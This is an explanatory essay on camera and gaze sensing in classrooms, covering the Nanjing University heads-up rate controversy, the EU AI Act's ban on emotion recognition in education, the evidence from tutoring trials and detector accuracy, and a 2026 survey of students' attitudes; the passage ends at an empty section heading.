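*Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026), which concerns software that pairs students during lessons, proposes a procedure for disagreements. The software would tell students what was about to happen and give them a structured way to state their preferences, which the teacher could overrule. Under this procedure, the teacher could still come to the stuck student's desk after she had declined help, but she would first get a message saying so and a chance to reply.

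## The case for keeping sensing out of education

Opponents of classroom sensing want schools and universities to do without it altogether. They expect the school to keep control under any consent form or setting, because it writes the rules and also marks the work. If a teacher can overrule a student's refusal after sending her a message, for example, the school still decides how much control she has. Opponents also argue that students cannot easily leave a school and that software cannot reliably tell what a student feels. Many add that constant observation would harm learning even if the software made no mistakes.

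### Nanjing University's heads-up rate

In November 2026 Nanjing University, one of China's most prestigious, faced an outcry that combined these objections. It had reportedly spent about 31.5 million yuan ($4.7 million) on a "smart classroom" system for 113 rooms on its Xianlin campus. According to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026), a collection of Chinese reactions in English, the system could reportedly detect faces, track whether students had their heads up or down and whether the teacher was standing, sitting or walking, and flag "sensitive words" in discussions.

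A leaked screenshot showed a partly filled lecture hall from three cameras, with figures underneath. Of the 159 students in the class, 95 were present, an attendance rate of 59.75%. The "heads-up rate", the share of students with their heads raised, was 92.63%. That matches 88 raised heads out of 95, so the software seems to have left out the 64 absent students. A lecture that two-fifths of the class had skipped could therefore score above 90%. Many of the students present had computers on their desks, so some of the raised heads may have been facing screens.

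Shen Bin (沈彬, 2026), in *一流学府何必强求抬头率？*, a commentary asking why a top university should insist on a heads-up rate, reports a teacher's warning to a class group chat. The teacher wrote that attendance data from the system would count directly towards students' marks and that serious cases could lose the right to sit the exam. On 4 November the university denied that attendance would affect marks. In the same statement, summarised in Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026), it said that the system no longer counted raised heads and did not collect or recognise faces "without authorisation". "No longer" implies that the system had counted raised heads before, and "without authorisation" leaves room for authorised facial recognition.

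The critics had different objections. One, who writes a WeChat account called "Words that sting", accepted that there might be good reasons for the system but thought the university should have consulted staff and students and obtained their consent. This critic could presumably accept the cameras after a proper consultation, a position closer to that of the human-centred designers than to that of people who would ban sensing.

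The blogger Ye Kefei objected that the heads-up rate is an unreliable proxy for attention, because students lower their heads to read a textbook and may keep them up while daydreaming. Ye also expected students to keep their heads up for show once the rate affected their assessment. Consent would not prevent this, since students who had agreed to the cameras would still have the same incentive. Shen made a similar point about the university's motto, which begins with the character for sincerity. In this view, a student who sits up straight to earn marks is learning to be insincere.

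Teachers also have reasons to perform. In Sixth Tone's *Heads Up! Can China's AI Classrooms Really Tell When Students Are Learning?* (2026), students at two other Chinese universities say staff have told them that heads-up rates now count towards teachers' evaluations. Han Yanyan, a lecturer in southern China, had never thought about heads-up rates until her university assigned her a classroom with cameras. She then caught herself repeatedly telling students to look at her, which interrupted her teaching. Caixin found that several universities already collect such figures, including how full the front rows are.

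### Why opponents do not trust a consent form

Children must go to school by law, and university students can leave only by giving up their degree. A student who refuses a camera in her lecture hall would have to miss the lecture, and would lose marks if attendance counts. Privacy International, a campaign group, argues in *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* that the imbalance of power between a school and its pupils undermines any real choice for pupils and their parents. It adds that teachers may accept the technology for fear of losing their jobs. EU data protection law discourages reliance on consent between unequal parties for much the same reason.

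The group's map, published on 9 November 2026, records named schools, vendors, incidents and regulatory actions around the world. In the Indian state of Karnataka, a planned attendance system would scan faces in more than 52,000 schools and link to the database that verifies who receives free midday meals. A child's lunch would then depend on a scan, so a family that relies on those meals could hardly refuse. In Serbia, investigators learned only from procurement records that schools had cameras capable of facial recognition, so nobody had asked the families about them.

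Privacy International collects these cases to campaign against the technology, and asks the public to send in more. The cases show how schools can introduce cameras badly, but not how often they do. Most concern facial recognition, which identifies pupils, rather than sensing. They matter here mainly because a school that installs cameras for one purpose can later run different software on the pictures. The Nanjing screenshot showed attendance and raised heads side by side.

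New York State bans schools from using facial recognition, and in November 2024 the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to education recommended that countries ban it from educational institutions. Neither measure would necessarily have stopped software from calculating the heads-up rate, because it can count raised heads without identifying the students.

### Unreliable readings and constant observation

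Doubts about machines that read emotions predate the current systems. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American regulation, notes that in 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the field as "built on markedly shaky foundations". The Brookings Institution, a think tank, later recommended a federal ban on police use of the technology, but not a complete ban, because it saw some plausible uses. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, draws on a review of research on faces to argue that facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions, but that the evidence doesn't support treating any one configuration as a reliable sign of an emotion regardless of context.

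Teachers misread faces too, but a teacher who thinks a student looks frustrated can ask her, and will probably have forgotten the frown by the next day. Software may store a "frustrated" label and show it to someone who was not in the room.

Better detectors would weaken the objection that sensing is unreliable, but not the objection to constant observation. Learners have to do things that look bad for a while, such as guessing wrongly, asking a naive question or staring out of the window to think. A student who knows she is constantly recorded has a reason to avoid these things, because someone might look at the record, even if nobody ever does. A perfect detector would make this worse, because she could never be confused in private.

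Privacy International argues that teaching depends on trust between pupils and staff, so monitoring works against the purpose of a school. Ye describes the university as a place for free exchange between adults who trust one another, and regards the heads-up rate as a tool for exam-cramming schools. A system that flags sensitive words would threaten free inquiry more directly, because students and lecturers could get into trouble for what they discussed, not only for how they sat.

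The experience of Han Yanyan, a university lecturer, shows how cameras might inhibit classroom conversation. For her first class of the autumn, she had planned to chat with students about their social lives and about using AI for homework. When she saw the cameras, she dropped the jokes and kept to the textbook. "I second-guessed every sentence," she told Sixth Tone. She did not know what the system stored or whether it would count in her annual review. Her anxiety began to ease only after several months, when she noticed that the university had not disciplined any of her colleagues on the basis of the data. This is one person's account, and a lecturer worried about her job is in a different position from a student. Her account also suggests that people partly get used to cameras, though she still could not ignore them.

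The argument is strongest against a classroom camera that nobody can turn off, and much weaker against software that a student runs on her own laptop for twenty minutes and then closes. To exclude the software as well, opponents have to argue that using it will not stay voluntary in a school. A teacher may be able to see who has turned it off, or most of the class may leave it on, so that refusing looks like having something to hide.

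### The European Union's ban

The European Union has turned part of this view into law. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*). Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

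Recital 44, part of the Act's preamble, gives the reasons. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings. It also says the systems may lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights, and cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

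The imbalance of power explains more of the ban than the weak science does. The science is just as weak in a shop or an airport, where the Act does not prohibit emotion recognition. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) describes an earlier draft, adopted by the European Parliament, that would also have banned it in law enforcement and border management. The final ban covers only work and education. Elsewhere, emotion recognition generally counts as "high-risk", meaning it is legal but carries extra duties. In education, the Act prohibits it unless the medical or safety exception applies, although Han and colleagues call it high-risk.

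The Commission reads that exception narrowly. Medical use covers only certified medical devices, and safety covers only protecting life and health, so a school could not rely on the exception to catch thieves. General checks on students' wellbeing do not qualify. Even where the exception applies, a school should use the system only as far as strictly necessary, and may not reuse the data for anything else.

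The Act has since been amended, but this ban remains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. They cover AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The amendment also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition that remains legal, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

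Much depends on how the Commission applies the ban to particular uses. Its examples include these:

| Use of AI | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| A school uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Banned |
| A university tracks where students look during an online exam | Not banned |
| The same exam software also detects anxiety | Banned |
| Software infers emotion from how someone types | Banned |
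| Software infers emotion from what someone has written | Not banned |
| A school requires a language app that recognises emotions | Banned |
| A learner picks the same app for herself, outside any school | Not banned |
| Trainee teachers or actors use emotion recognition in role-play | Allowed if the results cannot affect their marks or certificates |
| A school uses emotion recognition to detect depression or burnout | Banned |
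| Emotion recognition assists a student with autism for medical reasons | Allowed under the exception |

The typing and writing examples differ because the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Keystroke rhythm is biometric data, but the content of an essay is not.

### Learners who want the help

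A ban also applies to students who would have agreed to sensing. A student who often gets stuck without noticing might want a laptop that detects this, but the Act bars her university from offering one that infers her emotions, however good its consent procedure is. She can still use such an app at home if she knows about it and can afford it, but students who depend on what their university provides go without. This is awkward for opponents of sensing, because people who build these systems justify them partly by the needs of students whom schools serve badly.

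Opponents can reply that schools often limit students' choices for the sake of the group, and that when some students agree to sensing, a student who refuses becomes more conspicuous. But the role-play example suggests that a narrower rule is possible, since the Commission allows emotion recognition there if the results are kept out of assessment. A legislature could allow hints on a student's own screen on the same condition, although someone would have to check that the results were kept from her teachers.

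A ban may also make it harder to find out whether sensing helps. The draft described in *EU law and emotion data* exempted research done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A trial in an ordinary classroom would probably not be exempt, and both sides need such trials to settle whether the benefits are real.

### Where does emotion end and attention begin?

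The Act's preamble gives happiness, anger, embarrassment and shame among its examples of emotions. It does not mention attention, though the list is open-ended and the Commission wants a broad reading. The preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that labels a student "tired" may be legal where software that labels her "bored" is not, even if both rely on the same drooping eyelids. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, makes a similar criticism. It notes that software can mistake expressions of pain and fatigue for emotions, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods or systems that detect emotions only as a side function.

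A court could decide either way on whether detectors of mind wandering, such as the one in the biology tutor Guru, are banned. They use eye movements, which are biometric, to infer a state of mind that most people would not call an emotion. This falls between recording where a student looks, which is not banned, and using emotion recognition to infer her attention, which is banned.

The heads-up rate might be legal in Europe. The AI Act does not count detecting an obvious movement as emotion recognition unless someone uses the movement to infer an emotion. The Commission also says the ban does not cover software that gauges a crowd's general mood, because such software does not infer any particular person's emotions. A university could argue that a percentage for a whole lecture hall is similar. Critics would answer that the only reason to count raised heads is to judge attention.

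### Feelings in ordinary activity data

An institution that is banned from using sensors can still infer the same things from other data. Horiuchi compares two systems that give an institution the same judgement about the same person, one using brain signals and the other using text or behaviour. If a rule covers only some data sources, the institution can switch to one that isn't covered. This could easily happen in a school with a tool like the Moodle emotion detector tested in Ecuador, which analysed forum posts as well as camera and microphone data. An EU university could remove the camera and microphone, keep the part that labels a post "anxiety", and apparently stay outside the ban.

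Such guesses can be weak. In one study that Horiuchi cites, language models estimated people's personalities from old Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the people's own reports. A weak guess can still do harm if a school acts on it. Horiuchi would therefore regulate any technology that produces a judgement about an identifiable person's mental state, whatever data it uses, and add stricter duties where the method is invasive or hard to refuse. The rule would still apply to output labelled "engagement" if the school treated it as evidence of what a student thinks or feels. It would not apply to a record of clicks that nobody interprets as a state of mind. Horiuchi offers this as a way of classifying systems and has not tested it in practice.

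The objection that cameras observe students constantly also applies to activity data from learning software. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* describes software in England that can time how long a pupil takes over a question and compare her with other users across the country. The state has collected named pupil records since 2002 and keeps them indefinitely. Replacing sensing with activity data therefore doesn't avoid the objection unless there are also limits on what the software records and how long the school keeps it. But a student can close the platform and work a problem out on paper unobserved, which she can't do in front of a camera.

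## Does sensing improve learning more than ordinary activity data?

Supporters and opponents of sensing disagree about rights and about the factual question of whether students learn more when software watches them. The answer also matters to people who would leave the decision to the learner, because a student cannot sensibly decide whether to turn on a camera without knowing what she would gain.

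The clearest evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned students to two versions of one tutoring program, since students who volunteer for a camera may differ from those who refuse it. Both versions would give the same kinds of help, but one would time it using only answers and response times, while the other would also use the student's gaze or face. Researchers would compare test scores, preferably some weeks later, because a hint can bring a student's attention back for a minute without her remembering anything from it. They would also include every assigned student in the analysis, even those for whom the camera never triggered any help. The main trials so far each miss at least one of these conditions.

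### Eye-tracking trials up to 2021

GazeTutor, a biology program from 2012, was an early attempt. If a student looked away from the animated tutor and the picture for five seconds, the tutor stopped, said something like "I'm over here you know" and then repeated itself. D'Mello and colleagues report that in an experiment with 48 undergraduates, this feature improved learning on questions that required deep reasoning, but only for high-aptitude students.

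In 2017 they published a stricter test, in which 104 undergraduates read a 57-page text about surface tension that readers tend to find dull. When a reader's eye movements suggested that her mind had wandered on a page, the software usually asked her a multiple-choice question about it. If she got it wrong, the software encouraged her to reread the page and then asked another question. Each of these readers had a partner in the control group, who got questions on the same pages regardless of the partner's own eye movements. This design, called a yoked control, helped isolate the value of sensing, because questions in the middle of a text improve comprehension anyway.

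Sensing made no difference overall. On test questions they had not seen before, the sensed readers got 57.6% right and the control readers 58.1%.

D'Mello and colleagues found a benefit only when they sorted the pages by how likely each reader's mind was to have wandered. On pages where the control reader had probably drifted and the sensed reader probably had not, sensed readers got 64% right and control readers 49%, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). The groups did not differ significantly on pages with any other combination.

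That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the questions, because it compares attentive readers with inattentive ones. The control readers who drifted offer a better comparison. They scored 49% on pages where their partners were attentive, which made a question less likely to appear, and 52% on pages where their partners had also drifted, which made one more likely. By this rough measure, a question raised a drifting reader's score by about three percentage points.

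The questions also led some readers to skim for keywords they expected to need. The researchers tested comprehension only straight after the reading, which may have been too early. In a later laboratory study by Caitlin Mills and others, software asked readers whose attention had drifted to explain the main idea in their own words. According to Hutt and colleagues, this did not improve comprehension immediately, but a week later these readers remembered more than a control group.

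Hutt and colleagues' classroom trial of the biology tutor Guru had a similar result. They assigned 107 high-school students to gaze-triggered hints, 41 to hints that ignored their gaze, and 36 to no hints. The three groups did about equally well on tests right after the lessons. Three weeks later, only less knowledgeable students who had received exactly one hint showed a benefit.

Even that benefit is uncertain, because the researchers excluded the 155 of 327 gaze-group sessions in which the software gave no hint. This undid part of the random assignment. The gaze group was left with only sessions in which the detector had found some drifting attention, while the control groups still included students who had paid attention throughout. The researchers then grouped the remaining sessions by number of hints, which also groups students by how attentive they were. These choices could have hidden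 a benefit as easily as created one.

GazeTutor helped students with higher aptitude, while Guru helped those with less prior knowledge. Aptitude and prior knowledge are different things, so both results could be true, but researchers who examine several subgroups are also quite likely to find a benefit in one of them by chance.

The evidence that gaze-triggered hints hold students' attention is somewhat better. In the Guru trial, students who got these hints reported less mind wandering than students who got none, but they did not report more interest in the lessons or more effort.

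### Two trials from 2026

Liu and colleagues came close to the ideal design with AttentiveLearn, their system of virtual-reality lectures and follow-up quizzes. They randomly assigned 36 university students to two groups. Both groups had three weekly lectures on Bayesian statistics and an exam in the fourth week. After each lecture, students answered six questions on a phone app, which were based on where they had looked during the lecture for one group and random for the other.

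Students in the first group rated how accurately the quizzes matched their lapses at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.9 in the other group, although nobody had told them how the app chose the questions. They also reported more motivation and engagement. Liu and colleagues saw some improvement on the weekly tests, but the groups did not differ significantly on the final exam.

Only 28 students finished the course, 13 in one group and 15 in the other. By the usual statistical standards, a trial that small can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, far more than most teaching methods achieve. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

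The app could also personalise quizzes without the eye tracker. It used activity data, the questions students typed into its chat, to estimate how confused they were about each part of a lecture, and could write a second quiz based on that estimate. Both groups had the second quiz, so the trial does not show which source of information was more useful.

Danry and colleagues found a clearer gain with their gaze-tracking glasses and AI assistant. Participants recalled 96.3% of what the researchers asked about with the assistant, against 88.9% in the control condition. The plausible range for the difference (the 95% confidence interval) is 1.3 to 13.5 percentage points. Unlike the Guru result, this is an average over all participants.

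Their scores on definitions and on understanding of concepts were also slightly higher, but not significantly so. The recall result had a p-value of 0.0187, so a gap at least this large would arise less than 2% of the time if the assistant made no difference. But testing three measures made it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by three, which gives 0.056, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The participants did not feel that they had understood more.

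### How often detectors are right

Hints that arrive at the wrong moment may explain some of these weak results. Researchers usually judge detectors by precision, here the share of alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of wandering minds that the detector finds. A cautious detector may have high precision but low recall, while one that flags nearly everybody has high recall but low precision. The F1 score combines them, and is low if either is low:

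F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that ten students in a class of 40 are mind wandering, and that a detector has a precision and a recall of 0.4. It sends ten alerts, of which four are correct and six are for students who are paying attention. It misses the other six students who are mind wandering. Picking ten students at random would find two or three of the mind wanderers on average, so the detector is only slightly better than guessing.

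Guru's detector performed at about this level when Hutt and colleagues tested it live with 39 students in a classroom. The software asked students whether their minds were wandering, both after alerts and at random times. The detector had a precision of 0.32, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.40, compared with a chance F1 of 0.24. An earlier test on recorded data gave an F1 of 0.59, but it left out the moments when the eye tracker lost track of the student's eyes. In the class of 40, the live figures would mean about 17 alerts, about 12 of them wrong.

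An F1 of 0.40 is also less impressive than the comparison with chance suggests. A program that flagged all 40 students would get the same F1, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so we can't tell much from the score about whether the alerts are useful. However, the detector did pick up something relevant to learning, since its estimates of how much students drifted had a correlation of −0.20 with their later test scores, compared with −0.04 for the students' own reports.

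More recent detectors are not clearly better. Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets, always on people whose data was not used in training. Half of the datasets came from EEG headsets, which are impractical for most learners. The table shows the model with the highest F1 for each camera and eye-tracking dataset. The second column gives the share of moments in the whole dataset when learners' minds were wandering.

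| Recording | Minds wandering | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, gaze, teaching videos | 46.7% | 61.1% | 72.4% |
| Laboratory, face, lecture | 40.5% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Laboratory, gaze, same lecture | 40.5% | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory, face, reading | 37.5% | 43.9% | 88.3% |
| Home, gaze, teaching video | 40.8% | 40.5% | 81.0% |
| Home, gaze, reading | 37.6% | 37.3% | 90.3% |
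| Home, gaze, reading and listening | 30.8% | 37.1% | 83.1% |
| Home, face, lecture | 24.3% | 35.4% | 53.5% |

The alerts were least reliable at home, where students would be most likely to use such software on their own. In two of the home datasets, precision was no higher than the rate of mind wandering, so an alert was about as accurate as a random guess. Recall was high there because most moments were flagged. Bodonhelyi and colleagues warn that false alarms at current rates could frustrate learners and make them disengage. Only one of the 14 datasets included a measure of comprehension, so the benchmark cannot show whether a better detector would improve learning.

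Protecting privacy may make the models' predictions worse. On the face recordings, the best models were trained on everyone's data in one place and had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.61. Models trained by federated learning scored between 0.24 and 0.37, which was below chance. But a neural network trained centrally did almost as badly, so the low scores may be due to the type of model. On two of the gaze recordings, federated models came within about five points of the best.

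### What a face or a pulse reveals

Face data is less useful than gaze data for detecting attention. When Hutt and colleagues compared the two on the same classroom data, their face detectors had F1 scores of about 0.3, against 0.45 to 0.49 for gaze and 0.23 for chance. Combining the two did not improve detection, except by helping to fill gaps when one signal was missing.

Emotions are even harder to identify, because different feelings can produce the same signal. Becerra and colleagues cite research linking a raised heart rate to stress and anxiety, and a study linking it to intense effort and engagement. They also cite research linking theta brain waves to emotional stress, meditation and heavy demands on memory. So a racing heart alone can't show whether a student is absorbed in a problem or panicking and in need of help.

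If a tutor misreads a student's emotion, even a kind response can be the wrong one. The mathematics tutor in *MathBuddy* (2025) reads emotions from both a student's messages and face, then challenges students who seem positive and motivates those who seem neutral or negative. A student who concentrates with a blank expression may therefore get encouragement when she is ready for a harder problem, and one who smiles out of embarrassment may get a harder problem when she is lost.

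It is also unclear whether tutors that read faces teach better. Feng and colleagues tested theirs on simulated students, which were AI programs paired with videos of real people's expressions. Human and AI judges rated how empathetic the tutor's replies were, but the test did not measure learning.

Average accuracy can hide large errors for some groups. Neurodivergent learners, including autistic learners and those with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), may not show attention or emotion in the way a detector expects, and neither may learners from different cultures. Bodonhelyi and colleagues left neurodivergent participants out of two of their home datasets to keep results comparable. They describe the shortage of data on neurodivergent and culturally diverse learners as a serious obstacle. They also cite research linking mind wandering to traits of ADHD. Sensing might therefore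 be most useful to some of the learners for whom its accuracy is least certain.

The same applies to ethnic groups. At the high school where Hutt and colleagues ran their trial of hints, 9% of students were Black. Suppose a detector in such a school was right 80% of the time for other students but only 50% of the time for Black students, which for a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy would still be 77%, so a school that saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem.

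### What software achieves without a camera

Sensing has to improve on software that already works fairly well. Before anyone added an eye tracker to the tutoring program Guru, researchers had found it as effective as small-group tutoring by novice human tutors. Guru uses activity data to decide what to teach, discussing a concept further if a student's answers show that she has not understood it.

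Asking questions at regular points in a text or lecture is even simpler. It requires no information about the student, yet it improves comprehension, which is why D'Mello and colleagues also gave questions to their control group. The sensed readers did no better overall than that group, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the questions. This is the strongest evidence against the need for sensing, although it comes from one text and one group of undergraduates.

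Activity data may also contain some of what sensors detect. Bodonhelyi and colleagues found that detectors worked better on recordings from just after learners noticed their minds wandering than on those from just before. They think this is because learners go back over what they missed. Video software can record rewinding without a camera, although it would not detect a student silently rereading a paragraph.

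Gaze might still give software information that clicks do not. When Hutt and colleagues added simple data from Guru's own records to the gaze data, detection did not improve. This would be some evidence that activity data cannot replace gaze, but the researchers suspect that the data they added were too crude to be useful.

Sensing could also save students time, even if it doesn't raise their scores. D'Mello and colleagues describe AttentiveReview, which estimates a learner's pulse through a phone's camera during lectures and picks out the lecture the learner seems to have found hardest. In a trial with 32 people, those who reviewed only that lecture learned about as much as those who reviewed everything, in a third of the time. However, a short quiz might also have identified the hard lecture.

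### Too few students to tell

Small trials cannot settle whether sensing has a modest benefit. The 34 experiments that Becerra and colleagues examined had a median of 29.5 participants, and only one had more than 100. Most were designed to show that the technology could work, and the reviewers consider its effect on learning largely untested. They call for trials that compare body sensors with less invasive alternatives.

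The lack of significant results therefore does not prove that sensing doesn't help. But a school has little reason to reduce students' privacy for a benefit that researchers have not yet shown. A trial would need about 390 students in each group, or about 780 in total, to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, a small but useful gain. That total is about 26 times the median sample size in Becerra and colleagues' review.

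## What students said about gaze and emotion sensing in a 2026 experiment

Students may dislike sensing even if it helps them learn, and a trial that compares only test scores would not show that dislike. Han and colleagues asked students directly. They presented the results in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and won a Best Paper Award there.

In the first stage of the experiment, 132 university students in Australia watched videos of AI systems and rated each one. In the second, they compared six ethical concerns, two at a time. The students joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and all spoke English as their first language. Two-thirds were undergraduates, and most described their knowledge of AI as basic or intermediate.

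### Six videos

Each video asked the student to imagine working on puzzles in a tutorial class. The researchers varied whether students were told that the software was sensing them, whether it tracked their gaze to detect attention or read their face to detect emotion, and whether it responded with a system hint or a teacher alert. Two videos had no sensing, and the other four paired each type of sensing with each response.

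The first two videos did not mention sensing. In one, the software sent an automatic hint when it "thinks you are struggling". In the other, it notified the tutor, and a message told the student that the tutor was on the way. Before the other four videos, students read that "another system" would observe them to decide whether they needed help. The scripts for these videos described software that either tracked the student's gaze or used the laptop camera to read emotions on the student's face. No script gave the student a way to decline the hint or the visit.

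After each video, students rated 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six were about learning, for example "Using this system could make my learning process easier", and six were about feelings such as enjoyment, anxiety and fear of making mistakes.

### Camera or teacher, anxiety rose about as much

Students rated the system much less favorably once they heard about the sensing. The average rating for whether it would make learning easier, which the researchers call efficiency, fell from 3.60 to 2.56, or from mild agreement to mild disagreement. Anxiety rose from 3.03 to 4.22, and the expectation of better grades fell from 3.50 to 2.66. Only one rating hardly changed, for the statement that the system would help so much that students would not really learn (3.08 to 3.12).

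Han and colleagues report that worry about the software flagging a student as struggling rose from 2.70 to 4.00. The 2.70 looks like a mistake, because their separate averages for the two videos without sensing are 4.05 and 2.84, which have a midpoint of about 3.45. The real increase was probably about half a point.

The researchers had expected students to prefer gaze tracking to face reading. A face seems more personal, attention has a clearer link to learning, and European law is stricter about inferring emotions. But students rated the two within 0.15 points of each other on all 12 statements, and average discomfort was 4.34 for gaze and 4.31 for faces. Both averages were near the top of the scale, which left little room for one to be worse than the other. In a separate study, *A decade later*, 369 participants watched videos of learning analytics systems and also reported low willingness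 to share data for both emotion detection and gaze tracking. A university is therefore unlikely to win students over by tracking their eyes instead of their faces.

The type of help did make a difference. The table gives the average ratings for each combination, with gaze and face together.

| Statement | Hint, sensing not mentioned | Hint, sensing | Teacher alert, sensing not mentioned | Teacher alert, sensing |
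|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would make learning easier | 3.91 | 2.88 | 3.29 | 2.23 |
| Would leave me in control of my pace | 3.59 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| Would help me get better grades | 3.56 | 2.84 | 3.44 | 2.49 |
| Would be more enjoyable | 3.52 | 2.27 | 2.62 | 1.73 |
| Would make me anxious | 2.22 | 3.93 | 3.84 | 4.50 |
| Would make me uncomfortable | 2.56 | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.55 |

Students were about as anxious when a teacher was alerted and nobody had mentioned sensing (3.84) as when they got a hint and knew a camera had prompted it (3.93). Their discomfort and sense of control over pace were also nearly equal in the two cases. Compared with a hint and no mention of sensing, telling students about the sensing raised anxiety by 1.7 points, and alerting a teacher instead of giving a hint raised it by 1.6. Doing both raised it by 2.3, less than the sum of the two, perhaps partly because the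 scale stops at 5.

So students objected to help they had not asked for as well as to being recorded. If a university replaced its cameras with activity data but still sent tutors to students' desks, they would probably still feel much of the anxiety. A private hint triggered by a camera would not remove it either. Of the four combinations, only the hint with no mention of sensing had an anxiety rating below the middle of the scale.

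Students saw some value in the teacher's visit. They expected a teacher alert, presented without mention of sensing, to make learning easier than a hint that relied on sensing (3.29 against 2.88), although both made them anxious. The teacher came uninvited in every video that included one, so the ratings do not show what students think of a teacher who comes when they ask.

### What students wrote

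After the last video, students could comment on all the systems in their own words. One researcher sorted the answers, most of them one to three sentences long, into themes. An answer could count towards several themes.

| Theme | Students who raised it, out of 132 |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and discomfort about constant monitoring | 78 |
| Disrupted learning and loss of control | 66 |
| Software misreading emotions or thoughts | 58 |
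| Privacy and misuse of data | 44 |
| Learners who do not fit the expected pattern | 32 |
| Embarrassment and judgement by others | 25 |

Some students expected that monitoring meant to protect their attention would instead distract them. "I have to act and force myself to look more attentive," one wrote. Another said they would have worn a mask and sunglasses to class or stayed away.

Students who wrote about control mostly objected to the teacher alert. One found it "a little patronising" for a computer to assume that she needed help, and thought that university students, as adults, should ask for it themselves. Another did not want help before being ready for it.

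Students gave specific reasons to expect errors. One said their face could look upset or angry when they were concentrating. An autistic student, who often had unusual facial expressions and did not make normal eye contact, expected the software to draw unnecessary attention to them. Others mentioned ADHD, or suspected the designers of facial recognition had white faces in mind.

Students mentioned embarrassment least often. Those who did mention it worried that repeated visits from the teacher would show classmates who was struggling and might lead to bullying. Other students may also have felt embarrassment, since students wrote only what came to mind. After the teacher-alert video without sensing, the average rating for worry about being flagged as struggling was 4.05.

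Concerns about privacy and autonomy overlap in the students' comments. One student called the monitoring "an invasion of personal space and autonomy". The second stage of the experiment made students choose between privacy and autonomy.

### Which concerns came first

Students first rated how much 18 possible problems concerned them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Three problems covered each of six principles: privacy, autonomy, transparency, accuracy, fairness and learning beneficence (helping students learn). Average concern was 4.14 for privacy, 4.10 for autonomy and 2.73 for fairness, the lowest of the six.

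For the other three principles, the average hides large differences. Students worried more that the software would misread their behaviour and emotions than that it would fail to notice when they needed help. They also worried more about it ignoring their pace of learning than about missing out on its help.

On transparency, students similarly cared more about being told how the university would use their data, and what risks and flaws the system had, than about understanding how its algorithm worked. A university using a gaze classifier would therefore address their concerns better by saying who will see the results than by explaining how the classifier works.

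Among privacy issues, students were more concerned about others, including teachers, learning their emotional states than about data breaches. This suggests that they cared more about social privacy than security, though the wording may have exaggerated the difference. The statement on emotions describes something that could happen to the student, while the statement on breaches, "Protecting my personal data from breaches", describes a safeguard. A student might give the safeguard a low rating because she has no objection to it.

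The researchers then chose one statement to represent each principle and paired each statement with every other, making 15 pairs. Students picked the statement in each pair that concerned them more. The table shows how often students chose each statement, and the last column gives the strength the researchers calculated from these choices.

| Principle | Statement students saw | Times chosen | Share of its comparisons | Strength |
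|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Students not having choices about whether and how this technology is used | 515 | 78% | 0.39 |
| Privacy | Students not controlling their private information held by the technology | 462 | 70% | 0.27 |
| Transparency | Students not knowing how the technology evaluates their attention and emotions | 269 | 41% | 0.09 |
| Learning beneficence | The technology not helping students to learn effectively | 261 | 40% | 0.09 |
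| Accuracy | The technology not accurately determining when students need help | 248 | 38% | 0.08 |
| Fairness | Students not being treated equally and fairly by the technology | 240 | 36% | 0.08 |

The choices add up to 1,995, but 132 students making 15 comparisons each should produce 1,980. The extra 15 match one more student's answers, perhaps those of one of the nine people the researchers excluded for failing an attention check. Dividing by 133 students instead of 132 would lower each share by less than one percentage point.

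Transparency might have come closer to autonomy and privacy if its statement had been about data use. The statement in the table is closest to understanding how the algorithm works, which concerned students less than other kinds of transparency they had just rated. Han and colleagues list not being told about data use and risks among students' highest-rated concerns, along with the lack of consent and of a way to opt out.

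The choice of statement matters less for fairness, which also came last in the ratings. Han and colleagues found this surprising because algorithmic bias is well documented. They suggest that students may not know much about the problem, or may have wanted to avoid sensing altogether and so cared less about whether it treated everyone equally. The 32 comments about learners who do not fit the expected pattern show that many students did think about fairness.

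### Working out the strengths

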